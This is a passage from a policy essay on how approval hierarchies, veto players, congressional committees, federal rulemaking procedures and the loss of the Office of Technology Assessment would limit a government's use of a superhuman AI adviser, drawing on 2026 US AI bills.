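Clearances also catch mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares two ways of arranging reviewers. In a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a project before it goes ahead, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

If each reviewer passes 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, five reviewers in a row pass 59% of the good projects (0.9⁵) and 0.2% of the bad ones (0.3⁵). *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends this analysis to committees, which decide by an agreed number of votes.

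| Arrangement | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Five, and all must agree | 59% | 0.2% |
| Five, and four must agree | 92% | 3% |
| Five, and three must agree | 99% | 16% |
| Five, and any one is enough | almost 100% | 83% |

A government that now sends proposals through five offices in turn could instead ask all five at once and require four to agree. It would approve many more good projects, but also a few more bad ones.

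The best number of reviewers depends on how good the proposals are to begin with. Let *s* be the share of proposals that are good. If a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the average value of a proposal after *n* reviewers is

s × 0.9ⁿ − (1 − s) × 0.3ⁿ

When only 10% of proposals are good, the government does best with four reviewers. The best number falls to two when half are good and to one when 80% are. Once 90% are good, the government does best with none, because reviewers would block more value than they protected. So as advice becomes more reliable, a government should need fewer approvals. A superhuman adviser's proposals would nearly always be good, but they would go through an approval system that people built for much worse ones.

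If a bad project does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, two reviewers are worthwhile even when 99% of proposals are good. That holds only if the reviewers can tell good projects from bad ones. Officials who couldn't find the flaws in a superhuman AI's plans would approve bad plans as often as good ones, and each added official would only lower the chance that any plan went ahead.

Following Bowen's advice to keep asking also weakens the filter. If a bad project gets five independent tries with each of the five reviewers, its chance of passing them all rises from 0.2% to 40%. So a government that lets a proven adviser resubmit a plan without limit might still want to require a lobbyist's AI to show what has changed since its last attempt.

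Some approvals would still be needed however reliable the AI's advice became. A parliament votes on spending because the money belongs to the public, and a company has rights over its own sewage works. Leaders need the parliament's and the company's agreement even if neither is a good judge of the proposal.

### Veto players

Political scientists call such people veto players. George Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defined them as individuals or groups who must agree before the status quo can change. It distinguished institutional veto players, such as the two chambers of Congress, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a coalition government. Tsebelis developed the idea further in his 2002 book, *Veto Players*. Unlike the arithmetic of clearances, his theory starts from what each player wants, so it attributes a refusal to the player's preferences rather than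 to chance.

In the wastewater case, suppose nobody samples any sewage works now, and the adviser recommends sampling 40 a week. Each minister has a preferred number and will accept any number that is closer to it than zero is. A minister who prefers 25 will therefore accept anything below 50.

| Veto player added | Preferred number | Would accept | All players so far would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
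| Health minister | 40 | fewer than 80 | fewer than 80 |
| Finance minister | 25 | fewer than 50 | fewer than 50 |
| Environment minister | 15 | fewer than 30 | fewer than 30 |
| Defence minister | 20 | fewer than 40 | fewer than 30 |

Tsebelis called the options that can defeat the status quo its winset. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or, as with the defence minister here, leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it. If the government added a player who wanted no sampling, the winset would be empty.

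Policy is generally harder to change when there are many veto players and they want very different things. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* explains that to predict which change they will make, we also need to know who makes the proposal and who can only respond to it. The health minister will propose 29 sewage works if she can make a final offer, while the environment minister will propose 15 if he makes it. The adviser's correct answer, 40, cannot pass in either case.

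The adviser could still change what the players want. If the environment minister prefers 15 because he thinks a larger programme would find nothing more, good evidence might raise his preferred number to 21, and he would then accept 40. But if he prefers 15 because his inspectors are already overworked, he could still refuse even if he believed the evidence.

Zeckhauser (1981) argued in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* that people choosing a policy should consider its chance of adoption, which depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. Suppose sampling 40 sewage works would be worth £100 million and sampling 29 would be worth £80 million. If the larger programme has a 20% chance of adoption and the smaller one has a 70% chance, the smaller one has the higher expected value, £56 million against £20 million.

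Zeckhauser examined ten pieces of environmental legislation and described ways to spread costs and benefits. Officials can combine a proposal with another one, phase it in, or manipulate uncertainty about who will lose. An honest adviser could use the first two tactics. For example, it might put the sampling in a bill that also gives the environment ministry more inspectors. Manipulating uncertainty would be harder to do honestly, and a rival minister's adviser would probably see through it.

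### How committees get their territory

The chair of a legislative committee can usually stop a bill by never scheduling a vote on it. The committee is not strictly a veto player, though, because the full chamber can take the bill away from it.

In the US House of Representatives, the Speaker sends each new bill to one or more committees on the advice of the parliamentarian, a non-partisan official. The political scientist David King studied these decisions in *Turf Wars* (1997). The House's written rules assign broad subjects to committees, but new problems keep appearing that the rules don't mention. In those cases, the parliamentarian looks at where similar bills went before. Ambitious committees exploit this by holding hearings on a new subject and writing bills that only just fall within their existing territory. Once the House has sent them a few such bills, they have a precedent. King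 found that when the House rewrites its rules, it mostly confirms territory that committees have already won.

In *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991), Keith Krehbiel instead explained committees as a response to legislators not knowing what the bills they vote on will do. The chamber lets some members specialise in a subject and gives them influence over it in return for what they learn. Those members would have less reason to do the work if everyone else could rewrite their bills at will. Krehbiel argued that the chamber's majority stays in charge, and that committees usually resemble the whole chamber more than a group of members with a stake in the subject.

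If Krehbiel is right, a superhuman adviser could give every member the expertise that committees exist to provide, and the majority might allow committees less time. If King is right, committees would use the adviser to claim new subjects. An AI that had read every past referral could word a bill so that it went to a particular committee. Congress doesn't always want more expertise, and in 1995 it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment.

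### One department and a hundred committees

The 9/11 Commission asked Congress to reorganise its committees to create "a single, principal point of oversight and review for homeland security". O'Hara (2019) notes that the commissioners considered this one of the most important of their 41 recommendations. Congress could carry it out alone, at little cost, because each chamber writes its own rules.

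In 2004 the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. That September, according to the Congressional Research Service, a temporary House committee recommended creating a permanent one for homeland security. The House did so in January 2005. But the Center for Public Integrity's *Is Congress failing on homeland security oversight* describes how congressional leaders, under pressure from powerful chairs, left most of the scattered oversight system in place.

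The number then rose. The Annenberg Public Policy Center later counted 92 committees and subcommittees, plus 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups. A statement to the House Rules Committee (2014) put the figure at more than 100 and criticized a decade of "jurisdictional turf battles". In November 2020 the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee and two former chairs wrote to House leaders, still asking for the change.

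O'Hara and the Atlantic Council (2020) both describe the reform of congressional oversight as the only 9/11 Commission recommendation left undone, but the government also never moved the CIA's paramilitary operations to the Pentagon. Still, Congress did the least with the advice addressed to itself, though it had pressed other bodies to carry out the commission's recommendations.

The harm from having many committees is harder to measure than their number. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the department spent the equivalent of 66 work-years answering congressional inquiries in 2009, or about one work-year for every 3,000 of its more than 200,000 employees. The critics are more persuasive when they complain of conflicting instructions. Former senator Bob Graham thought a more rational programme for identifying the most serious threats would have made the country safer from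 a biological attack. Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice-chair, told the Center for Public Integrity that oversight becomes less rigorous as more committees take part.

The committees had a defence that Krehbiel's theory would support. In Roll Call's *Oversight confusion hinders security policy* (2011), a spokesman for the chair of the House Transportation Committee said that the committee and the department both existed to keep travellers safe, and that many other departments also report to several committees. Members who have studied shipping for years probably understand the Coast Guard better than newcomers would.

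Expertise could justify several committees but hardly a hundred. The Heritage Foundation's *Stopping the Chaos* proposed six, three in each chamber. Positions on consolidation also tended to depend on people's jobs. Chairs of the Homeland Security Committee asked for it, while committees that would lose jurisdiction defended the existing arrangement. This fits King's account better than an explanation based on expertise.

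A superhuman adviser would have added little knowledge here, since the commission and several think tanks had already agreed on the remedy. It might have designed a better trade, using Zeckhauser's idea of phasing to delay the new rules for six years, when many of the current chairs would have left their posts. But the House adopts its rules afresh every two years, so a later House could have dropped the plan before it began.

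### An AI bill in Congress

The same system of committees now handles laws on AI itself. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (House of Representatives, 2026). The draft ranged from school curricula to safety rules for the largest AI models, and it left blank the name of the committee that would receive it. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, it would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times what the centre was receiving.

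*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as a single bill. Its drafters therefore split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. This reverses Bowen's packaging. Splitting makes it more likely that some of the draft will get through committee, but less likely that all of it will. If every committee has an 80% chance of approving what it receives, a single bill has a 17% chance of getting through all eight. If 11 bills need one committee each, about nine will get through on average, but the chance that all 11 do is only 9%.

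The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor, which Obernolte called "a frustratingly slow process". He thought Congress could still combine them for a vote in December.

The rules for the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. Companies that train such models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and also to the Science Committee for a period the Speaker would decide later.

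On the same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill went to the Homeland Security Committee. Three House committees now had bills on the most powerful models.

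The bills' wording helps explain the difference. The FRONTIER Act describes itself as regulating AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", and Lieu's bill gives its powers to Homeland Security. King would expect drafters to choose such words with a committee in mind. But the FRONTIER Act may mention commerce simply because the Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states.

Committees were one obstacle to the FRONTIER Act, and disagreement between Trahan and Obernolte over its substance was another. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Trahan published an outline under which stronger state laws would survive. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of the month, and she was considering going ahead without him,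 according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had not released the full text. An AI could have written the legal text in minutes, but Trahan and Obernolte still had to decide how much power to leave to the states.

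Party leaders can bypass committees when they want a bill badly enough. On 30 November the House Rules Committee sent a long and complicated bill on construction permits towards a floor vote. *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Jim McGovern, the committee's top Democrat, objected that the bill had skipped the usual hearings. A bill can also pass one chamber almost unanimously and stall in the other. In September the House voted 417 to 3 to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, but Senate Democrats blocked the bill on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a determined minority.

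Some members of Congress wanted a single panel for AI, much as the 9/11 Commission had wanted one for homeland security. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, declined to rule one out. By the end of November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a single panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December.

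The election also shows that real approvals are far from independent, since it will change the chairs of all the House committees at once. According to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026), Frank Pallone is in line to replace Brett Guthrie as chair of Energy and Commerce. A Democratic majority may make several committees friendlier to safety rules, but it will not remove the other veto players. President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, while overriding his veto would take 290 and 67 votes if every member voted.

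Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. An AI adviser could have a revised FRONTIER Act ready that morning, with a private estimate of which senators might be persuaded. Trahan would still have to reintroduce the bill, and the House would have to decide again which committees should receive it.

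## Legal timelines for making rules and advice at machine speed

A president who accepts a superhuman adviser's recommendation can often act on it through a federal agency instead of waiting for Congress to pass a new law. Congress has given agencies the power to fill in the details of many existing laws by writing rules, which bind companies and citizens as firmly as statutes do. But the agency has to follow a legal procedure, and parts of it take a set number of days however good the recommendation is.

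### How an agency makes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic steps for making federal rules. An agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may send written comments. After considering them, the agency publishes a final rule with a short statement of its purpose. People affected by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious".

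Courts, Congress and presidents have since made each step more demanding. In *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity*, McGarity (2013), a law professor at the University of Texas, told a Senate subcommittee how the short statement had grown. Courts now expect a reasoned explanation and a rational answer to every important comment. He said companies hire consultants to attack every detail of a proposal, knowing that one unanswered point can invalidate the rule. In June 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a federal rule on air pollution that drifts between states because it thought the agency had probably failed to answer one such objection properly.

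Since 1993, most agencies have also had to send significant rules to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), before publishing the proposal and again before publishing the final version. Significant rules include those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and for these the agency must also estimate costs and benefits. In 1996 Congress added a waiting period before a major rule takes effect, to give itself time to overturn the rule.

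AI could shorten much of the work in between by gathering the evidence, drafting the rule, estimating its costs, sorting the comments and replying to each one.

### A rule that takes no time to write

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a superhuman adviser gives a US health agency a finished proposal for a major rule requiring sewage works to let officials take weekly samples. Existing law lets the agency issue such a rule. The adviser answers all the comments on the day the comment period closes.

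| Step | Days | Ends on | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House reviews the proposal | 90 | 1 April | Ceiling, set by executive order |
| Public comments | 60 | 31 May | Usual minimum, set by executive order |
| White House reviews the final rule | 90 | 29 August | Ceiling, set by executive order |
| Agency publishes the rule and waits | 60 | 28 October | Minimum, set by statute |

The rule takes effect after 300 days if nobody sues. A court could suspend it for much longer.

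A president could cut this time without asking Congress. White House reviewers may finish early, although they can also get extensions. According to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*, a review typically lasted 60 days but could take 120 or more. If reviewers with their own AI took one day for each review, the total would fall to 122 days. A president could also shorten the usual 60-day public comment period, because the Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum, though courts have tended to treat about 30 days as the least they will accept. A 30-day comment period would bring the total to 92 days.

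An emergency can remove nearly all of the remaining delay. An agency may skip the proposal and the comments for "good cause", which means the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. On the same grounds, it can put even a major rule into effect at once. Agencies often use such exceptions. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that they issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Many of these are "interim final" rules, which bind people immediately while the agency invites comments. McGarity warned that they tend to become permanent, because nothing forces the agency to finish them.

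Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, which is a problem when an AI adviser sees further ahead than anyone else. A judge can see the emergency if a new disease is already filling hospitals, but if the adviser only predicts an outbreak for next spring, the agency would have to persuade the judge that a forecast justifies skipping public comment.

### How slow the procedure is

In the best-known critique of rulemaking, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that the process had become so loaded with procedures and outside reviews that agencies were looking for ways around it. Scholars call this buildup "ossification". In 2013 testimony he went further, calling the process broken. His main example was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits on dangerous substances at work. OSHA issued standards for asbestos,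 benzene and other chemicals in its early years, but by McGarity's account this work stopped completely in 2001.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) followed 16 rules from start to finish and found that they took just over four years on average. The four from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, averaged just over one year, while the four from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) averaged seven. One of the FDA rules, on the information that drug companies give doctors, took nearly 14 years. The sample was too small to represent all rules, and the starting dates were the agencies' own estimates. Still, by GAO's figures, about three-fifths of the time passed before the agency published its proposal.

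This early work is mostly the kind that AI could speed up. If a share *f* of the total time is fixed by law and AI does everything else *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

Four years is roughly 1,500 days, so the 300 days in the example are a fifth of the total. With AI working ten times faster than people, a rule would take 420 days instead of 1,500. An infinitely fast AI would save only another 120 days.

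Political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and law professor Jason Webb Yackee doubted that procedure had done as much damage as McGarity claimed. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), they compared nearly 2,800 proposals that the Interior Department published from 1950 to 1990, before and after the end of 1975, when the extra procedures were supposed to have taken hold. Rules did take longer in the later period. About 65% of the proposals that became rules did so within a year, down from about 90%. But 90% were still final within two years, and fewer than 1% took five years. The department also issued more rules than before and completed about the same share of its proposals, nearly nine in ten.

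Yackee and Yackee (2010) examined all the federal agencies that wrote rules between 1983 and 2006 and reported that their results "largely disconfirm" ossification. They even found signs that procedural requirements sped up some rules.

Pierce (2014), a law professor who had long accepted the ossification thesis, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that the Interior study counted only the time after the agency published its proposal, whereas studies that include the drafting put the total at six to eight years. He also objected that most of the rules in the study were uncontroversial. McGarity had by then conceded that ordinary rules move reasonably well, and limited his complaint to rules that companies will spend heavily to stop.

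Figures for individual agencies support this narrower complaint. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months for the rules it examined, and just over a year for the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. OSHA finished only four rules in the period studied, and they took a decade on average. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that economically significant rules took about two and a half years from when they first appeared on the government's agenda.

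The recommendations a government most needs from a superhuman adviser would probably be more like OSHA's rules than Medicare's. AI could help here more than the 300 days suggest, because agencies spend years preparing a proposal that can survive a lawsuit. But companies could also use AI to send in thousands of well-argued objections on the last day of the comment period. Although the agency's AI could answer them overnight, an official would still have to decide which were right.

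### Agencies that draft with AI

Some American agencies already want to speed up the drafting. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a reprint of that report, cites meeting notes in which Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The notes also record him saying that the department didn't need perfect or even very good rules: "We want good enough." A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

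The staff who objected pointed out that the department's rules keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding. Gemini is not a superhuman adviser, and their worry about its mistakes would not apply to one. But Zerzan's plan does show how the timetable changes when drafting becomes fast. The 30 days all fall before the first line of the table above, and the other 300 days remain. However, the 60-day comment periods on a hundred proposals can run at the same time. The law limits how quickly an agency can make one rule but not how many it can propose at once, and people without AI could not read all the proposals.

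AI can also help agencies repeal rules. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher 2026) describes how the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, hoped AI would help it rescind half of all federal rules. An agency normally has to follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to make one. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on car airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to use the good-cause exception to repeal rules they considered unlawful. This would let them skip the comment period, but the repeals could still be challenged in court.

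In May 2025 the British government reported a trial of Consult, an AI tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. The Scottish government used it on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and officials who checked its work found nearly the same themes. The British government hoped that such tools could eventually save 75,000 days of staff time a year. Consult reduces the time officials need to read responses, but people still need as long as before to write them.

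### Reasons that a machine wrote

Courts reviewing a rule look at the agency's reasons, so it matters whether judges will accept reasons written by AI. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn such rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concerns that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

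A challenger would first have to discover that an agency had used AI to write a rule. Agencies don't say which rules they wrote with AI, and readers may be unable to tell, as Ohio State law professor Bridget Dooling points out in an abstract posted in *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Courts also usually presume that officials did their work properly unless there is clear evidence that they didn't.

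Older cases suggest what judges might look for. In 1936, in a dispute over prices at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that subordinates may sift the evidence but that "the one who decides must hear". In 1941, in the same dispute, it held that courts should not question the responsible official about how he had reached his decision. Those cases concerned a formal hearing, and a judge might treat an ordinary rule differently. If the principle carries over, a superhuman AI could sift the evidence and would probably explain the rule more clearly than agencies do now. But the official who signed the rule would still need to have considered that explanation, which would be hard to claim after signing a hundred rules in a week.

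### Waste or protection

When OSHA proposed a limit on silica dust in 2013, it estimated that the rule would prevent nearly 700 deaths a year. At that rate, even a delay of the 300 days in the example would allow about 575 preventable deaths. Pahlka cites GAO's four-year average to argue that consulting the public about the government's own uses of AI would be "a death sentence" for those uses, since the technology would be out of date within months. But most of those four years came before the public saw a proposal, so a consultation could be much shorter.

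Others think the time is well spent. A Mercatus Center paper, which defends a still slower procedure with hearings and cross-examination, argues that getting some rules right could easily be worth the delay. The Yackees wondered whether agencies before 1976 had moved too fast. Proposals from the National Park Service, part of the Interior Department, grew from an average of about 1,200 words to 3,200 after 1976, which may mean that the agency was explaining itself better. Even McGarity praised the original procedure for letting the public comment and sue.

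The reviews also change rules. OIRA reviewed 12 of the 16 rules GAO studied, and 10 changed as a result, five of them in the text of the rule itself. One change shortened the period for which makers of dietary supplements had to keep samples from three years to two. That could have been a sensible correction or a favour to the industry, and GAO found that agencies did not consistently record who had asked for such changes.

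If the advice is correct, the public will find fewer mistakes in it, but other reasons for delay would remain. Sewage works need time to train staff and install sampling points before inspectors start fining them. Their owners may know things that no government record contains, such as which tunnel floods every winter. The procedure also has to work under later governments, which may use AI for other ends. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a formal model to show how a new leader could exploit AI-run procedures left by a predecessor. Today, a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents must persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI runs the agency's reviews, the leader's staff could keep rewriting a decision until it passed. A public notice and 60 days for comment would at least give the targets advance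 warning.

A superhuman adviser could gain much of the speed and keep these protections by starting early. In a quiet year, it could propose a sampling rule that takes effect only when the health secretary declares an emergency. The public would have 60 days to comment, and the courts could hear any lawsuit. When a new disease appeared, the rule would need only the secretary's signature. But the agency would have to spend months of staff time defending the rule before any outbreak had shown a need for it.

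## Absorptive capacity and the abolition of the Office of Technology Assessment

A sampling rule that takes effect only in an emergency is useful only if the health secretary can recognise one. Suppose a laboratory tells her that 40% of the genetic fragments in this week's sewage match no known organism. Someone with no background in the subject might think this was a disaster, but a microbiologist would know that sewage always contains a lot of unidentified material, and would ask whether any one unknown sequence had become more common from week to week.

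The microbiologist adds what management scholars call absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. (Wesley Cohen is not the Cohen of the garbage can model.) A ministry needs the same ability for public ends, even when it has access to advice and trusts it. The secretary can telephone the laboratory whenever she likes, and she believes the figure of 40%, which is correct, but she doesn't know what to do about it.

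### Why it takes knowledge to use knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal argued that absorptive capacity depends mainly on what people already know, because they learn by connecting new ideas to that knowledge. For example, students who had learned the programming language Pascal then learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Prior knowledge also helps people judge early signs that a new technology will matter. People in an organization need to know, too, which colleague could use a piece of news.

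An organization can employ a gatekeeper who follows outside research and translates it for everyone else. But Cohen and Levinthal thought a few gatekeepers might not be enough, because their colleagues need some background to understand the translation. They also doubted that a firm could quickly buy the ability to use outside research by hiring experts or consultants. Newcomers don't know the firm's procedures or particular needs, and little of this is written down.

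Their model of a firm, leaving out what it learns from competitors, is roughly

usable knowledge = M + γT

where M is what the firm's own research produces, T is the knowledge available outside, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of T that the firm can absorb. Doing more research raises γ as well as M. Suppose a ministry's own staff supply 10 units of knowledge, the outside world offers 100, and γ is 0.2. The ministry can use 30 units. If a superhuman adviser raises T to 1,000, the ministry can use 210, although its staff have learned nothing. But better staff also become more valuable. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.4 would have added 20 units before the adviser arrived and adds 200 afterwards.

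Cohen and Levinthal also described "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may not notice the next advance, so it sees no reason to start again, and catching up becomes more expensive. Their evidence was indirect, since they inferred the importance of absorptive capacity from how much companies spent on research, and it did not cover legislatures. The US Congress provides a different kind of test, because it built its own expert office and then closed it.

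### Congress hires its own experts

In the 1960s presidents sent Congress expensive proposals for spacecraft, missiles and supersonic aircraft, and the experts who explained them often worked for the agencies that wanted the money. George Miller, who chaired the House committee on science, complained, "We have to take a great deal on faith." Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that the wish for advice independent of the president did more than anything else to create the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Kunkle also quotes Charles Mosher, a Republican on the same committee, who called the way one colleague questioned expert witnesses "a revelation to me". That colleague had a doctorate and an engineering background.

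Congress created OTA in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set its policies. Committee chairs could request a study for themselves or on behalf of the senior minority member, and the board or the director could also start one. OTA's staff, who relied heavily on contractors and outside panels, set out options for Congress without recommending any. By 1995 OTA had about 190 employees, a budget of $22 million and around 50 publications a year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). The budget came to about $41,000 a year for each of the 535 members of Congress.

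OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities for study. Congress disliked this, and he left after about a year. John Gibbons, who succeeded him in 1979, kept OTA out of controversy and waited for committees to request studies. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) cites a 1991 project by two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, which found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible.

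The political scientist Bruce Bimber called this a "strategy of neutrality" in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). In his theory, experts who serve a single politician, such as a president, are pressured to supply what that politician wants. OTA served two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees, any of which could turn against it, so its staff were safest when they took nobody's side.

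Staying neutral was harder when the evidence favoured one side. In 1984 an OTA paper cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, which praised OTA's quality controls, accused some OTA staff of opposing the plan for political reasons. Gibbons chose three reviewers, who commended the paper and told him not to withdraw it. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's work on the shield "pernicious and distorted". An AI adviser would also be accused of political bias when the facts embarrassed a president, even if its advice was correct.

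### The votes of 1995

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink the legislature along with the rest of the government. Their first budget bill for Congress contained no money for OTA.

Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving OTA into the Congressional Research Service with $15 million. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that the House preferred his version to the original rescue plan by 228 to 201, but then rejected the amended plan by 214 to 213. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two members who were trying to vote. The next day leaders cancelled the result, and the House voted 220 to 204 to provide the money.

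The Senate voted against OTA on 20 July, by 54 votes to 45, leaving negotiators from the two chambers to settle the difference. Judging from their earlier votes, all but one of the Republican negotiators opposed OTA, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the negotiators agreed to close it, accepting that it was "a luxury". Houghton (1995), in *In Memoriam*, thanked its staff the day before it closed on 29 September.

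### Why OTA had too few defenders

Congress could have kept OTA and still met its spending limit. The office's budget was about 1% of the $2.2 billion Senate bill, and a Democratic opponent of the closure pointed out that the House bill was already $26 million under its limit, more than OTA's whole budget. Critics gave savings as one reason to close OTA, but closing one of its own agencies probably mattered more as proof that members were willing to cut Congress's own spending.

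Partisan suspicion explains the timing better. Democrats had controlled the House for OTA's entire existence, so Republicans had some reason to see it as the other party's office. The management writer Peter Drucker had predicted that OTA was guaranteed "to be a fiasco". An expert interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* thinks Drucker presumed that it could not survive in such a partisan place. But some prominent Republicans defended it. Senator Charles Grassley argued that without an unbiased source, Congress would have to rely on organizations with a stake in the programs they were describing (CSRL, 2026).

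Other critics said OTA was too slow. A study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. This was a real weakness that a superhuman adviser wouldn't share. But members had been making similar complaints since the 1970s, while OTA's budget mostly grew.

The weak-constituency explanation comes closest to the problem an AI adviser would face. Bimber observed that OTA's part in policymaking was "not as well formalized or institutionalized" as that of Congress's other support agencies. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of the bills that committees approve, and the budget rules depend on those estimates, but Congress could pass any law without a report from OTA. According to Cato Unbound, OTA's neutrality had earned it few enemies but no group that would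 fight for it.

Cato Unbound adds that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. That seems doubtful, because in 1995 the party would have been the Democrats, who had just lost control of Congress. OTA also had more support than this account suggests. A majority of the House voted to keep its work going, but it lacked support among the few legislators who wrote the final bill.

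### The offices that followed

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so reviving it would take little more than money and new appointments. FedScoop's *Attempt to reinstate the congressional technology office falls flat in House* reported that the House voted 217 to 195 against reviving it in 2018. The next year the House approved $6 million for the office, but the final budget left the money out.

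Congress gave some of the work to its auditor, the GAO, instead. In 2002 GAO tried out technology assessment with a study of using biometrics, such as fingerprints, at the border. By 2019 it had produced 16 assessments, and that year it opened a science and technology unit with 49 analysts and plans for 140. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) argued that the unit would grow only if committees came to rely on it. Unlike OTA, the unit belongs to a much larger agency that Congress uses every day, which gives it some protection. But in June 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget almost in half, although the final law that November kept it level.

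Several European parliaments set up their own technology assessment offices while OTA was still running. Britain's began in 1989 with donated money, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. It is best known for short briefings that members can read in a few minutes. The German parliament pays a research institute in Karlsruhe to run its office. Denmark abolished its public Board of Technology in 2012, and the board continued as a private foundation.

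Losing OTA may have made it harder for Congress to find experts elsewhere. Mclaren, in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, summarises research on hearing witnesses which found that committees that had relied on OTA have not been able to invite the same level of experts from research organizations since 1995. Cohen and Levinthal would expect this, because an organization needs some knowledge to work out who else has more. But the House also cut its committee staff by about a third in 1995, which may account for part of the drop.

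### Technical staff in government today

Those cuts were part of a longer decline. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) cites figures showing that since 1985 Congress had cut staff by half at House committees, by 41% at GAO and by 29% at the Congressional Research Service.
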